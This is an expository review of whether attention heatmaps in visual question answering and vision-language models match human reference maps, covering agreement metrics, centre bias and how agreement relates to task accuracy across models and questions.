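# Attention maps and task accuracy in multimodal models, and the dispute over attention as explanation

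## Attention maps, reference maps and the expected link with accuracy

Multimodal models take in more than one kind of data, most often images and text, and many of them contain a component called attention. Attention gives each part of the input a weight, a number that sets how much that part counts in what the model passes on to its next stage. Over an image, the weights form a heatmap, which researchers often use to explain why a model gave a particular answer. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 publications on explaining attention-based models and found that attention was the most common source of the explanations. If a heatmap shows what a model relied on, then models whose heatmaps fall on the right parts of an image should answer more accurately than models whose heatmaps fall elsewhere.

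### One question, one image

Most tests of that expectation use visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a written question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task and published about 250,000 images with 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. Many of the answers are a few words long, so a program can score them. Task accuracy is the share of answers a model gets right.

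*Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced one of the first VQA models with attention. The paper illustrates the model with a street photograph that shows bicycles, a window and a basket holding some dogs. The question is "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle", and the answer is "dogs". The model scales the photograph to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 regions. An image network describes each region i by a vector vᵢ, a list of numbers, and a second network turns the question into a vector.

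Attention then works in three steps. A small network compares each region's vector with the question's vector and produces a score sᵢ. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Finally the model takes the weighted sum of the region vectors:

c = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

The model adds c to the question vector and predicts the answer from the result. With only three regions, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give the regions weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in the average. If all 196 regions had the same score, each would get a weight of about half a percent. One region's weight can rise only if the weights of others fall. A large weight doesn't show whether a region supports or counts against an answer, which depends on the vector vᵢ and on what the model does with c afterwards.

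Yang and colleagues ran these steps twice, using the output of the first round as the question for the second. In the dog photograph, the first map covers the bicycle, the basket and the dogs, and the second narrows to the dogs. A third round did not improve accuracy further.

### From one map to several hundred

Questions have irrelevant parts too. A question about the number of horses in a photograph can end in several ways without changing its meaning, because the opening words "how many horses" carry nearly all of it. In *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2016) therefore built a model with co-attention, which computes one set of weights over image regions and another over the question's words. The model first computes the similarity of every word to every region, then uses these similarities to make each modality's weights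 depend on the other modality. It does this for single words, for phrases and for the whole question, so each question yields three image maps and three text maps.

Current models use the form of attention that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced with the Transformer architecture:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Each position that gathers information has a query vector (a row of Q), and each position that offers information has a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The score for a pair of positions is the product of the first one's query and the second one's key. Dividing the scores by the square root of the key length dₖ keeps them from growing so large that training stalls. Every layer computes attention several times in parallel, and each parallel copy, called a head, has its own learned projections and attention weights.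 Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer because a single head would average different kinds of information together.

A current vision-language model (VLM) usually joins an image encoder to a language model, which receives the image as a long sequence of tokens alongside the words. *Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) examined models that turn one 4K photograph into about 8,100 visual tokens. In one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, only 17 of the 576 attention heads placed more than 5% of their visual attention on the box around the evidence in a benchmark about small objects. The box covered 0.83% of the visual tokens on average, and the strongest head placed 17.9% of its visual attention there. A map that averages all 576 heads therefore mostly reflects the 559 that placed 5% or less on the evidence. In the newer Qwen3.5-4B, many layers use linear attention, which compresses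 the context into a state of fixed size, and Wang and colleagues studied only the 128 heads that still attend to every visual token directly.

Attention to the evidence also varies with layer depth. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the first layer spreads attention almost evenly over the image, while deeper layers, around the 16th to the 26th, concentrate it on the evidence. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four VLMs that read text from images. Evidence and other tokens received the same attention through roughly the first half of the layers.

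An attention map also depends on the token at which the weights are read. Qwen3.5-4B writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and every token it writes has its own weights. Wang and colleagues compared the attention that ten selected heads gave to the evidence and to a background area of equal size. At tokens that stated a visual fact, about 75% of the attention to these two areas went to the evidence. At the final answer token the share was 50%, so a heatmap from that token would make a model that works well seem unable to find the evidence. The heads presumably showed no preference there because the reasoning had already stated the facts.

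An attention map of a modern model thus depends on several choices about heads, layers and tokens. Kibria and colleagues call combining heads and layers a major issue for this kind of explanation, and they list several publications that show attention maps without specifying how the heads were combined.

### What the map is compared with

Judging whether an attention map is well placed requires a reference map. Researchers have obtained reference maps from eye movements, mouse strokes on blurred images, marked evidence and synthetic scenes.

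In *AiR*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used a headset with an eye tracker to record the eye movements of twenty people who answered 1,422 questions about 987 images, with three seconds to view each image. The researchers pooled the points where the eyes rested and smoothed them into a map. Because the same people also answered the questions, the researchers could draw separate maps for correct and incorrect answers. Gaze includes searching, though, and people looked at the relevant objects less often in the first second than in the next. Different viewers still closely resembled each other in where they looked. *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) gives their consistency as 0.895, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

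Eye tracking is expensive, and Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, replaced it with a task that online workers could do with a mouse. Workers saw a blurred image and rubbed parts of it to sharpen them. In the version that worked best, they also saw the correct answer and were told to sharpen just enough for someone else to answer the question. The maps change with the question. For one sports photograph, people sharpened the floor for "What type is the surface?" and the player and the racket for "Which game is being played?" Each map records a deliberate judgement about what another person would need to see, rather than where the worker looked. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) notes that people also add noise to the maps when they unblur irrelevant regions.

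Marked evidence regions do not record where people look. For the VQA-X dataset, which *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining* (2018) uses for evaluation, annotators outlined the objects or regions that most clearly justify the answer. Chen and colleagues used a program to derive their regions from existing object boxes, with one set for each reasoning step a question requires. Every point inside a marked region counts equally, and everything outside it counts as irrelevant.

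The program that renders a synthetic image sets the position of every object, so the location labels are exact and don't depend on an annotator's interpretation. Wang and colleagues rendered 499 scenes with small objects for this kind of test. Rendered scenes are usually simpler than photographs, though, so results may not carry over to them.

None of these maps marks the only region from which a question can be answered. For a picture of a cat and the question "What animal is present in the picture?", Das and colleagues point out that any region that includes the cat is sufficient, however large. The smallest sufficient region is hard to define, because people could probably still answer with random pixels blacked out. Models also use what surrounds the evidence. When Wang and colleagues removed all visual tokens outside the evidence box, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on V*, a benchmark about small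 objects, fell from 83.8% to 77.5%. Some of the attention that would count as misplaced under a strict box may well help the model answer.

### Plausible and faithful

An attention map that agrees with a reference map highlights what people consider relevant, but it may not show what produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process.

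They invented a system that classifies texts and displays a heatmap over the words with each decision. When the decision is correct, the heatmap highlights random content words, and when it is wrong, random punctuation marks. Users would soon find the heatmaps helpful, since a sensible-looking one accompanies a correct decision. Plausibility would correlate strongly with accuracy, but the heatmaps would not be at all faithful, because the highlighted words play no part in any decision.

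The distinction matters for VQA heatmaps because agreement with a human reference map measures plausibility. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) list attention over image objects among the plausible kinds of explanation and say that such explanations might not reflect the model's decision process. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, which takes up the dispute that began in 2019 over attention as an explanation of text classifiers, instead call attention weights faithful if they fall mostly on the words a human reader would judge relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg would call that plausibility, and their distinction is more useful. If a model relies on the wrong part of an image, an accurate heatmap will show that part, but a definition based on human judgement would rate the heatmap as less faithful.

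### Why better-placed attention should help

The weighted sum gives a reason to expect a link with accuracy. Yang and colleagues noted that an answer often depends on a small region, and that a single vector for the whole image mixes that region with noise from the rest. Attention increases the relevant region's share. If the weights fall on the window instead of the basket, little information about the dogs reaches the later stages through c, and the answer becomes a guess.

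A masking experiment supports the premise that answers depend on small regions of an image. Wang and colleagues masked the evidence in each image and, for comparison, an area of equal size elsewhere. Masking the evidence lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 22.1 percentage points more than masking the other area. People also show the expected link between attention and accuracy. In the eye-tracking data of Chen and colleagues, viewers who answered correctly had looked more at the relevant objects than viewers who answered incorrectly, for all eight types of reasoning step.

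But a model can be right without using the image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) found that in the original VQA dataset "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". A model that has learned these patterns can answer many of these questions correctly wherever its attention falls. A model can also attend to the right place and fail to recognise what is there. Chen and colleagues saw this in steps that ask for an object's attribute, where the models' attention was most accurate but their answers were least accurate. Reich and colleagues point out that a model with well-placed attention may also give a reasonable answer that is missing from the answer key, such as "boy" where the annotators wrote "man". So even if attention does what its designers intended, its correlation with accuracy should be well short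 of perfect.

### Three different correlations

"Attention agreement correlates with accuracy" can be a statement about architectures, about training runs or about questions.

In a comparison across architectures, each model's average agreement and accuracy form one data point. Das and colleagues compared two architectures this way and found that agreement rose slightly with accuracy. But architectures differ in much besides attention. A newer model may have a better image encoder, which could separately improve its heatmaps and its answers.

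Comparing training runs of a single architecture removes most of this confounding, because the design and the data stay fixed. Researchers train the model several times from different random seeds, which set the starting values of its parameters and often the order of the training examples. They then check whether the runs whose attention maps agree better with the reference maps are also more accurate. However, the runs may end up so similar that many are needed to detect any relation.

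A comparison across questions uses a single trained model, treats each question as a data point, and tests whether the model is right more often when its attention is better placed. Such a study can have thousands of points, but questions differ in difficulty. A large object in plain view is easy to locate and easy to name, and that alone can produce a positive correlation.

Comparing attention mechanisms can give a different answer from comparing single questions, even within one set of experiments. Chen and colleagues put four kinds of attention into the same VQA model and found that they ranked similarly on agreement with reference maps and on accuracy. Across single questions, the correlations between agreement and accuracy were mostly weak and sometimes negative for attention over a plain image grid. For one such mechanism, the coefficient was 0.27 on steps that verify an attribute and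 −0.14 on steps that relate two objects.

A more accurate model can have attention maps that agree more closely with the reference maps, even when agreement does not predict which of its answers are correct. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly with an average agreement of 0.25, and model B answers 70% correctly with an average agreement of 0.35. Suppose also that each model's average agreement is the same on the questions it gets right as on those it gets wrong. Agreement is then higher in the more accurate model, but it cannot be used to separate correct from incorrect answers within either model.

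The reverse is also possible. Suppose A's agreement averages 0.40 on its correct answers and 0.20 on its wrong ones, and B's averages 0.35 and 0.17. Within each model, higher agreement goes with correct answers. But A's overall average is 0.32 and B's is about 0.30, so B, the more accurate model, has the lower agreement.

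## How agreement and its correlation with accuracy are computed

Researchers first give each question an agreement score by comparing the model's attention map with the reference map for that question. They then relate these scores to accuracy across models, training runs or questions. Choices at either stage can change the result, and the choice of agreement measure can even change which of two models scores higher.

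### From attention weights to a map

The researcher begins the first stage by running the model and saving its attention weights, then reduces the weights from all heads, layers and output tokens to one map. The simplest way is to pick a layer in advance and average the weights across its heads. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, uses the last layer. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) uses the layer two thirds of the way up, on the argument that the model has interpreted the image by then but is not yet mainly choosing its next word.

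Other studies choose layers by testing them on images where the relevant evidence is already marked. *Seeing but Not Believing* labels each image cell 1 if it overlaps a marked evidence region and 0 otherwise. It then scores each layer by how well its average attention weights separate the two kinds of cell, and keeps the best 10% of layers. About 100 labelled examples were enough for a stable choice. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (2026) objects that this kind of selection is heuristic and that researchers must repeat it for each new model.

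Selecting the head with the highest score also carries a statistical risk, because part of that score is probably luck. The VLM Molmo 7B-D has 784 heads. Suppose none of them has any relation to accuracy, and a researcher picks the head whose agreement correlates best with correct answers on 200 questions. If the heads vary independently, that head would show a correlation of about 0.2 by chance alone. The researcher can remove this inflation with cross-validation, choosing the head on one part of the data and scoring it on the rest.

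The selected weights then need a common scale and grid. *Attend to Evidence* normalises over the image tokens only, so its map shows how attention is spread within the image, regardless of how much goes to the text. Each image token corresponds to one cell of a grid. Das and colleagues scaled both the model's map and the human map to 14 by 14 cells, while other studies enlarge the model's map to the size of the reference map. Enlarging a 14 by 14 map to 256 by 256 pixels produces 65,536 values, but at most 196 of them are independent, so the number of pixels cannot serve as the sample size in a significance test.

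Some studies also clean the map, because single cells can have very large weights for reasons unrelated to the question. This happens with attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention whatever they contain. *Seeing but Not Believing* looks for cells whose weight is more than ten times that of every neighbour, replaces each of these weights with the average of the neighbours' weights, and then blurs the map.

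### Measures of agreement

Let aᵢ be the model's weight for cell i, hᵢ the human map's weight for the same cell, and n the number of cells. Das and colleagues ranked the cells of each map by weight and computed the Spearman rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between cell i's ranks in the two maps. The result is 1 if the cells have the same order in both maps, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if the maps are unrelated. The formula requires that no two cells tie. Human maps can contain areas of equal weight, so Das and colleagues added noise of the order of 10⁻¹⁴ to break the ties and averaged the results of three trials.

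They chose ranks because the sharpness of an attention map depends on the temperature, a setting that divides the scores before the softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, and 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at a temperature of 10. The order of the weights stays the same, so the rank correlation does too.

But ranks ignore the size of the weights, which matters to the model. *Multimodal Continuous Visual Attention Mechanisms* (2021) therefore replaces rank correlation with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each map with the average of the two:

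JS(a, h) = ½ Σᵢ aᵢ log₂(aᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ hᵢ log₂(hᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (aᵢ + hᵢ) / 2

Identical maps have a divergence of 0 bits and maps with no overlap have a divergence of 1 bit, so lower is better.

An invented example with four cells shows how far the two measures can differ:

| Map | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Model A | 0.253 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.247 |
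| Model B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Model A spreads its attention almost evenly, but its weights rank the cells in the same order as the human map, so its rank correlation is 1.0. Model B matches the human map except that the two least important cells are swapped. Their rank differences are 1 and −1, so Σdᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

The divergence reverses the order. The average of B's map and the human map is (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05). The two maps have equal values in cells 1 and 2, so only the other two cells contribute to the total of about 0.012 bits. A's map differs from the human map in every cell. Their average is (0.4765, 0.2255, 0.1595, 0.1385), and the divergence is about 0.19 bits. If B were also the more accurate model, a study would find lower agreement in the more accurate model with rank correlation but higher agreement with the divergence.

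Evidence regions and eye movements call for other formulas, because they divide the cells into two groups. For evidence regions, a common choice is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen evidence cell has a larger weight than a randomly chosen cell outside the evidence:

AUROC = (1 / (|E| |N|)) × (number of pairs with aᵢ > aⱼ, for i in E and j in N)

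E is the set of evidence cells, and N is the set of all other cells. A tie counts as half a pair, and the chance level is 0.5.

For eye movements, normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) expresses the model's weights in standard deviations from their mean and averages them over the set F of cells where people's eyes rested:

NSS = (1 / |F|) Σ (aᵢ − μ) / σ, summed over i in F

A score of 0 is chance level, and a score of 1 means that the model's weights at those cells are, on average, one standard deviation above its mean weight. A smooth human map has no separate points to put into F. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which tests an explanation method for VLMs on the mouse-drawn maps of Das and colleagues, therefore fills F with the locations in the top 5% of the human map.

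Soft Dice adapts a measure of the overlap between two regions to graded weights. In its usual form, with yᵢ equal to 1 inside the evidence and 0 outside:

Soft Dice = 2 Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ / (Σᵢ aᵢ + Σᵢ yᵢ)

*Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used soft Dice to compare attention with boxes around the relevant objects. The score depends on how the researcher scales the map. If the weights sum to one and the evidence covers 20 cells, even a perfect map scores 2/21, or about 0.10. Dividing all weights by the largest one allows a perfect map to reach 1.

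Some studies correlate the weights themselves instead of their ranks, which gives the Pearson correlation. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare VLMs with human gaze, because it is easy to interpret and treats excess and missing attention alike. With cell 1 as both the evidence and the place where people looked, the two invented models score as follows:

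| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.012 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NSS | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| Soft Dice (weights sum to one) | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Model A scores surprisingly well on NSS and Pearson correlation because both subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which magnifies the small differences in a nearly flat map. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so it cannot distinguish the models. Of the measures in the table, the divergence and soft Dice are most sensitive to how little weight Model A gives the correct cell.

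Two recent scores rate uniform attention differently. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) divides the attention inside and outside an object's region by the number of tokens in each, then compares the two densities so that uniform attention scores one half. This keeps small objects from looking neglected just because they cover few tokens. For example, a head that places 17.9% of its attention on a box with 0.83% of the tokens has attention about 26 times as dense inside the box as outside. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) divides the mean weight inside the region by the largest weight anywhere in the image, so a uniform map would get the highest possible score, 1. The paper applies the formula to selected heads, which probably limits the problem, but the score would be a poor choice for comparing models whose attention differs in sharpness.

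With real maps, too, the ranking of models can depend on the metric. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, recorded the gaze of ten people on 33 images and prompted several VLMs to list the points where people would look. Gemini Pro came closest to human gaze on Pearson correlation, NSS and AUC, but GPT-4o came closest on Kullback-Leibler divergence. The models' maps came from these written answers, not from attention weights, but the same formulas apply to both.

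The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σᵢ hᵢ log(hᵢ / aᵢ), often disagrees with other measures because a single near-zero weight where people looked can make it very large. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* by deleting a random quarter of the high-valued pixels from human gaze maps. As a share of the distance between a perfect score and chance, scores worsened by 15% on Pearson correlation, 17% on AUC, 19% on NSS and 122% on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. On that last measure, a map that kept three quarters of its high-valued pixels therefore scored worse than a uniform one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem because mᵢ is always at least half of hᵢ.

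The measures usually agree, however. When Bylinskii and colleagues ranked a large set of saliency models (programs that predict where people look in an image) by Pearson correlation, NSS, AUC and two other measures, the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.76 to 0.98. The measures disagree mainly when models differ in sharpness or in how strongly they are biased towards the middle of the image.

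### Centre bias and the human ceiling

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and viewers tend to look there, so a map that highlights only the centre can agree with human maps whatever the question is. The mouse-drawn maps of Das and colleagues also show this centre bias. An artificial central map had a rank correlation of 0.458 with them, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the VQA models. A saliency model, which does not take the question as input, reached 0.497, and its maps had a correlation of 0.877 with the central map.

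To correct for the bias, Das and colleagues discarded every human map that correlated positively with the central map. The saliency model's correlation with the remaining human maps fell to −0.063, below that of the best VQA map, which fell from 0.264 to 0.114. However, the correction leaves only questions with evidence away from the centre, and a model may behave differently on them.

Other corrections change the measure. *Compressed-domain visual saliency models* (2016) lists AUC and NSS among the measures that favour centre-biased maps. Shuffled AUC takes its comparison cells from places where people looked in other images, most of them central, so a map of the centre scores about 0.5. *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction* (2021) rejects this measure because people do look at the centre more, and the measure would penalise a model for predicting this correctly. That objection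 is good if the aim is to predict eye movements, but weaker in VQA, where the aim is to find out whether attention follows the question.

Agreement also has an upper limit, because people differ from one another. Das and colleagues collected three maps per question and found an average rank correlation of 0.623 between people. Their best model's correlation with the human maps was 0.264, or 42% of this human ceiling. Such percentages depend heavily on the measure. In the data of Bylinskii and colleagues, a central map covers 67% of the distance from chance to the ceiling on AUC, 38% on Pearson correlation and 28% on NSS.

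Scores expressed as a percentage of the human ceiling also depend on how many viewers define that ceiling. Bylinskii and colleagues extrapolated theirs to an infinite number of viewers, which gives a Pearson correlation of 1. A single viewer's gaze predicts that of the others at only 0.53. The central map's score of 0.38 would be 72% of that lower ceiling, instead of 38%.

### Near-uniform maps that score well

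All of these problems appear in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* by Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), who trained four image-captioning models, one for each combination of two encoders and two decoders. The encoder, which turns the image into region vectors, was either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT). The decoder, which writes the caption, was either a Transformer or an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a memory from word to word. All four models divided the image into a 14 by 14 grid of regions and were trained on the same data with the same settings.

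In the Describe task, each model described the whole scene, and in the Social task, it said what a person in the image was paying attention to. The models learned the first task from about 414,000 image-caption pairs and the second from 3,299. An eye tracker recorded 49 people doing one of these tasks, 22 in Describe and 27 in Social, with 200 photographs that each showed at least one person.

An LSTM decoder has only one set of attention weights per word, and Christian and colleagues averaged these over the caption. The Transformer decoders have 32 heads each, so they chose one by five-fold cross-validation. They split the 200 images into five groups, found the head with the highest agreement on four of them, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been scored. The same head had the highest agreement every time, for both Transformers and both tasks. Choosing the best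 head on all the images would have inflated agreement by no more than 0.003. The procedure still gives the Transformers an advantage, because each is represented by the best of its 32 heads while each LSTM has only one map.

The researchers enlarged every map to 256 by 256 pixels and computed its rank correlation with each participant's gaze map for the same image. They averaged the correlations after a Fisher transformation, z = artanh(r), which makes their distribution more even. Their human ceiling is the average correlation between two participants, 0.272 in the Social task and 0.248 in the Describe task. The table shows agreement as a percentage of this ceiling, before and after a correction for centre bias:

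| Map | Social | Social, corrected | Describe | Describe, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 89 | 68 | 89 | 54 |
| ViT-LSTM | 81 | 66 | 83 | 63 |
| CNN-Transformer | 74 | 54 | 61 | 48 |
| ViT-Transformer | 57 | 52 | 48 | 36 |
| Centre prior | 74 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 54 | 66 | 32 |

Before the correction, the LSTM models reached 81% to 89% of the ceiling and the Transformer models 48% to 74%. The choice of decoder explained 43% of the variance in agreement, and the choice of encoder explained 9%. The decoders also differ in size and depth, so some of the decoder's effect may not come from the type of attention.

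The LSTM maps are almost uniform, however. Christian and colleagues measured sharpness by normalised entropy:

H = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ / log n

H is 1 for a uniform map and 0 for a map with all its weight on one cell. Human gaze maps had an entropy of 0.55 in the Social task and 0.62 in the Describe task, equivalent to an even spread over 18 and 26 of the 196 cells. The Transformer models had values between 0.86 and 0.95. Both LSTM models had values of about 0.999, equivalent to 195 cells. At that value, the weights typically differ from their average by roughly 10%, so the decoder receives a weighted sum close to a plain average of the whole image. The LSTM models therefore resemble the invented model A, because their maps rank the regions in a fairly human order but give them all nearly equal weight.

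The LSTM maps also changed little with the task. An LSTM model's Social and Describe maps of the same image correlated at 0.75 to 0.77, compared with 0.66 for people and about 0.35 for the Transformer models. Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps may fit gaze well because people explore a new image before focusing on any part of it, and a map that covers most of the image also covers these early glances.

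Much of the agreement came from centre bias. The centre prior is the average gaze map of the other 199 images, so it contains no information about the image under test. It still reached 94% of the ceiling in the Describe task, more than any of the four trained models. In the Social task, a mask that marked all the people in the image reached 98%.

To remove the bias, the researchers computed partial correlations, which measure how far two maps agree beyond what each shares with a third. With r(a,h) for the correlation between model and human map, and c for the centre prior, the formula is:

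r(a,h | c) = (r(a,h) − r(a,c) r(h,c)) / √((1 − r(a,c)²)(1 − r(h,c)²))

For the CNN-LSTM model in the Describe task, the average correlations are 0.22 between model and gaze, 0.23 between gaze and centre prior, and about 0.55 between model and centre prior. Putting these averages into the correction formula gives about 0.12. Christian and colleagues applied the correction to each image and participant separately and obtained 0.11, half the original 0.22. They recomputed the ceiling in the same way.

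After the correction, the LSTM models still scored higher than the Transformer models with the same encoder in all four comparisons, significantly in three. But CNN-LSTM fell behind ViT-LSTM in the Describe task, and Molmo, a much larger pretrained VLM that had been roughly level with CNN-LSTM, now clearly led it in both tasks. The correction alone could therefore change a correlation with accuracy computed over these models.

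The LSTM decoders also had an advantage on five other measures: Pearson correlation, NSS, AUC, shuffled AUC and histogram intersection. These results are weaker support than they seem, because the first four measures don't change when every weight moves closer to the average in the same proportion. Histogram intersection, Σᵢ min(aᵢ, hᵢ), responds to sharpness, but it penalizes a map more for missing a place where people looked than for adding one where they didn't. In the data of Bylinskii and colleagues, a uniform map scored 0.33 on it, not far below the 0.38 of a single human viewer. Blurring the maps raised every model's agreement by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the ceiling but didn't change the order of the four models.

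Which design looks more human also depends on whether the reference is gaze or brain activity. When Christian and colleagues used the same attention maps to predict brain scans of eight other people, maps from the CNN encoder predicted them better, and the type of decoder made no overall difference.

Christian and colleagues measured agreement between model and human attention. They used a caption score to choose the best version of each model during training, but did not test whether the models with more human-like attention wrote better captions. Their four models would have been too few for a convincing test.

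### Relating agreement to accuracy

Comparisons across models usually compute a rank correlation between average agreement and accuracy. A large test set makes the averages precise, but the correlation has only as many data points as there are models. With two models, as in the comparison by Das and colleagues, it can only be 1 or −1. With four, even a perfect match between the two orders has a two-sided p-value of 0.08, because 2 of the 24 possible arrangements are a perfect match or its exact reverse. *VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021) compared five VQA models with human gaze, and with five models only a perfect or perfectly reversed order passes the usual 5% threshold. Ten models would need a correlation of about 0.65. Finding no significant relation across a handful of models is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

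Over single questions, accuracy usually takes only the values right and wrong. The standard statistic is the point-biserial correlation, which is the Pearson correlation with one variable coded as 0 or 1:

r_pb = ((x̄₁ − x̄₀) / s) × √(n₁n₀ / (n(n − 1)))

Here x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the average agreement on correctly and wrongly answered questions, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of questions in each group, n is their total, and s is the standard deviation of agreement over all of them. *Mind's Eye* measured agreement as the share of attention on the correct option and found a correlation of 0.34 over 200 puzzles. The correlation rose to 0.41 after a normalisation meant to remove irrelevant background attention. The model's answers had not changed, so the increase came entirely from the normalisation.

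The point-biserial correlation normally cannot reach 1. If agreement follows a bell curve and a model answers correctly exactly when agreement is above some threshold, the coefficient is 0.80 for a model that is right half the time and 0.58 for one that is right 90% of the time. Two models with different accuracies can therefore have different coefficients even if agreement perfectly separates right from wrong answers in both.

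Single answers are also noisy, which lowers the correlation much further. Suppose a researcher sorts questions into ten equal groups by agreement, and accuracy rises in even steps from 40% in the lowest group to 60% in the highest. The correlation is 1 over the ten group averages and about 0.13 over the single questions. Both are correct, but the first measures how regular the trend is and the second measures how well agreement predicts whether a single answer is right, so the two kinds of coefficient are not comparable. In Sun and colleagues' captioning experiment, for example, a trend curve rises steadily with agreement, while the rank correlation over the unaveraged items is 0.28.

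VQA scores often have more than two levels, because an answer can earn partial credit when only one or two annotators gave it. Ordinal regression suits such data, since it uses the order of the levels without assuming that the steps between them are equal:

log(P(Y > k) / P(Y ≤ k)) = βx − θₖ

Y is the score of an answer, k is one of the score's levels, x is agreement, and θₖ is the threshold that the regression estimates for level k. Each additional unit of x multiplies the odds of a score above any given level by e^β, so a positive β means that higher agreement goes with better answers. The researcher can add other variables, such as question type or the size of the relevant object, to remove some of the effect of difficulty.

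With thousands of questions, a very small β can be statistically significant, so its size matters more than its p-value. The observations are also rarely independent, since several questions may concern the same image and several models may answer the same question. Treating them as independent makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Christian and colleagues faced the same problem in their analysis of agreement, which had 38,956 observations but only 49 participants and 200 images. They used a mixed model, a regression with added terms for each participant and each participant-image pair. A regression of accuracy on agreement needs similar terms for images, and for questions if it pools several models.

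## Comparisons across architectures

Two comparisons of VQA models, from 2016 and 2022, found that the more accurate models also had more human-like attention. Comparisons of other models and tasks found no consistent relation, and the largest one found that attention became less human-like as accuracy rose. Most of these studies covered only two to five models, so a single model could determine the result.

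### Early VQA models

Das and colleagues compared the stacked attention network of Yang and colleagues, which answered 58.9% of questions correctly, with the co-attention model of Lu and colleagues, which answered 62.1%. The co-attention model has three image maps per question, so the comparison involves four maps:

| Attention map | Task accuracy | Agreement | Agreement after the correction for centre bias |
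|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 58.9% | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention, words | 62.1% | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-attention, phrases | 62.1% | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention, whole question | 62.1% | 0.264 | 0.114 |

All four maps are far below the human ceiling of 0.623, and the saliency model outscores them only before the correction.

Das and colleagues concluded that attention seems to become slightly more human-like as VQA models become more accurate. The whole-question map supports this, since its agreement with human attention is 0.015 higher than that of the stacked attention map, a difference of between two and three times its standard error. But the word-level map's agreement is 0.003 lower than that of the stacked attention map, which comes from the less accurate model. After the correction, all three co-attention maps have higher agreement than the stacked attention map, but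 only the whole-question map leads by clearly more than the sampling error. Both models learned only to predict answers, not to produce human-like maps, and Das and colleagues call it fortuitous that some of the maps are interpretable.

A model's importance maps can also resemble human attention maps when the model has no attention mechanism. In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) computed importance maps for such a VQA model in two ways. The first, guided backpropagation, traces the probability of the answer back to the pixels and discards negative contributions. The second covers one cell of a 16 by 16 grid at a time with a grey patch and records how far the probability of the answer falls. Agreement with the human maps of Das and colleagues was 0.292 for the first method and 0.173 for the second. The first score is higher than that of any attention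 map in the table. The gap between the two scores, which come from the same model, is also about eight times the largest gap between the two architectures. If researchers extract maps from two architectures in different ways, the extraction method could easily affect the scores more than the architecture does.

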